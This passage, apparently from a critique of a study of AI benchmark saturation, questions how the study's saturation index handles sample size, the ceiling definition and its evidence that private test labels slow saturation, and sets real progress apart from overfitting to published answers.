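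The same scores therefore indicate either high saturation or almost none. In an ordinary significance test, which would use all 1,000 items, the first model would be significantly better than the fifth, since the gap is three standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues reduce the sample size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. But a large benchmark can detect smaller differences, so it is hard to see why the index should discard most of that ability.

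The next table shows how much this matters for five of their benchmarks. The last column applies the same formula with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | Index with full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
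| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The benchmarks stay in the same order, but their levels change completely. Akhtar and colleagues report a similar pattern across all 60 benchmarks. When they switched to the full sample size, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks but poor for counting how many are saturated.

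The index also leaves out half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model always reaches it, however low its score. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 even though its top score is about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation but still count it as very high saturation in their totals.

### What predicts saturation

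By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of a similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with free-form answers.

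Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, and recommend larger test sets for this reason. Larger test sets measure differences more precisely, but part of the finding follows from the formula, which gives a larger benchmark a lower index even when the scores are the same. If the benchmark in the worked example had 10,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.75 to 0.41. Testing whether models spread out more on larger benchmarks would require comparing the gaps between their scores directly.

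#### Four private benchmarks

Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, with no statistically meaningful difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders should not rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, goes further in its conference slides, listing private test sets under "myth busting" and saying that they have no protective effect once people know what the data are like.

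The evidence is too thin for the stronger claim, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated, so four benchmarks drawn at random would have a 6% chance of including none of those 29. Even the best possible result for private labels, with none of the four highly saturated, would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

Comparing the average index is a more sensitive test, but not by enough. If the index varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the averages of four private and 56 public benchmarks has a standard error of

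0.3 × √(1/4 + 1/56) ≈ 0.16

Private labels would have to lower the index by about 0.3 for the difference to reach two standard errors. That is a large effect, roughly the gap between TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam in the table, so a smaller but useful benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The comparison is also observational. Organisers may be more likely to hide the labels of benchmarks that they expect companies to compete on, and that competition might make those benchmarks saturate quickly. The study therefore provides no good evidence that private labels slow saturation, but it can't rule out that they do.

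### Real progress and overfitting

Even a much larger comparison of this kind wouldn't tell us whether private labels prevent overfitting, because a benchmark can saturate without any. Suppose the five best models score between 94% and 95% on 1,000 programming problems. There are two very different ways in which this could have happened:

- The models have become good at programming. They would score about 95% on new problems of the same kind. Private labels would have made no difference, and the benchmark has simply done its job.
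- The models have learned the published answers, and would score only 70% on new problems. Private labels could have prevented this, provided that the answers were not available somewhere else.

The index is 0.97 in both cases because it depends only on the scores and the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a good sign if it reflects real mastery of a task.

Overfitting can make a benchmark look less saturated. If only the top model has learned the answers, it might score 95% while the fifth-best scores 70%. The index is then close to zero, which suggests that the benchmark separates the models well, although the gap doesn't reflect programming ability. Private labels would remove this false gap and raise the index, so they could be working as intended even if public and private benchmarks have similar indexes.

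LiveBench and LiveCodeBench support this distinction. Both add new problems over time so that models can't have memorised them all, yet both still have high saturation indices. New problems make old answers less useful, but several companies can still build equally good models.

Faulty labels also cause saturation, even when they are private. If a sixth of the answers are wrong, models that weren't trained on the test answers will cluster just below 84%. As with the time-series collections, keeping the labels private may even prolong the problem.

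The most direct way to tell progress from overfitting is to test the same models on new data, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. The near-perfect scores on MVTec AD are not enough to tell which occurred, because either would produce them.

MacrOData is closer to stagnation than to saturation. Its best detectors are hard to tell apart on real data, but the supervised random forest's lead suggests better detectors would still have some room to stand out.
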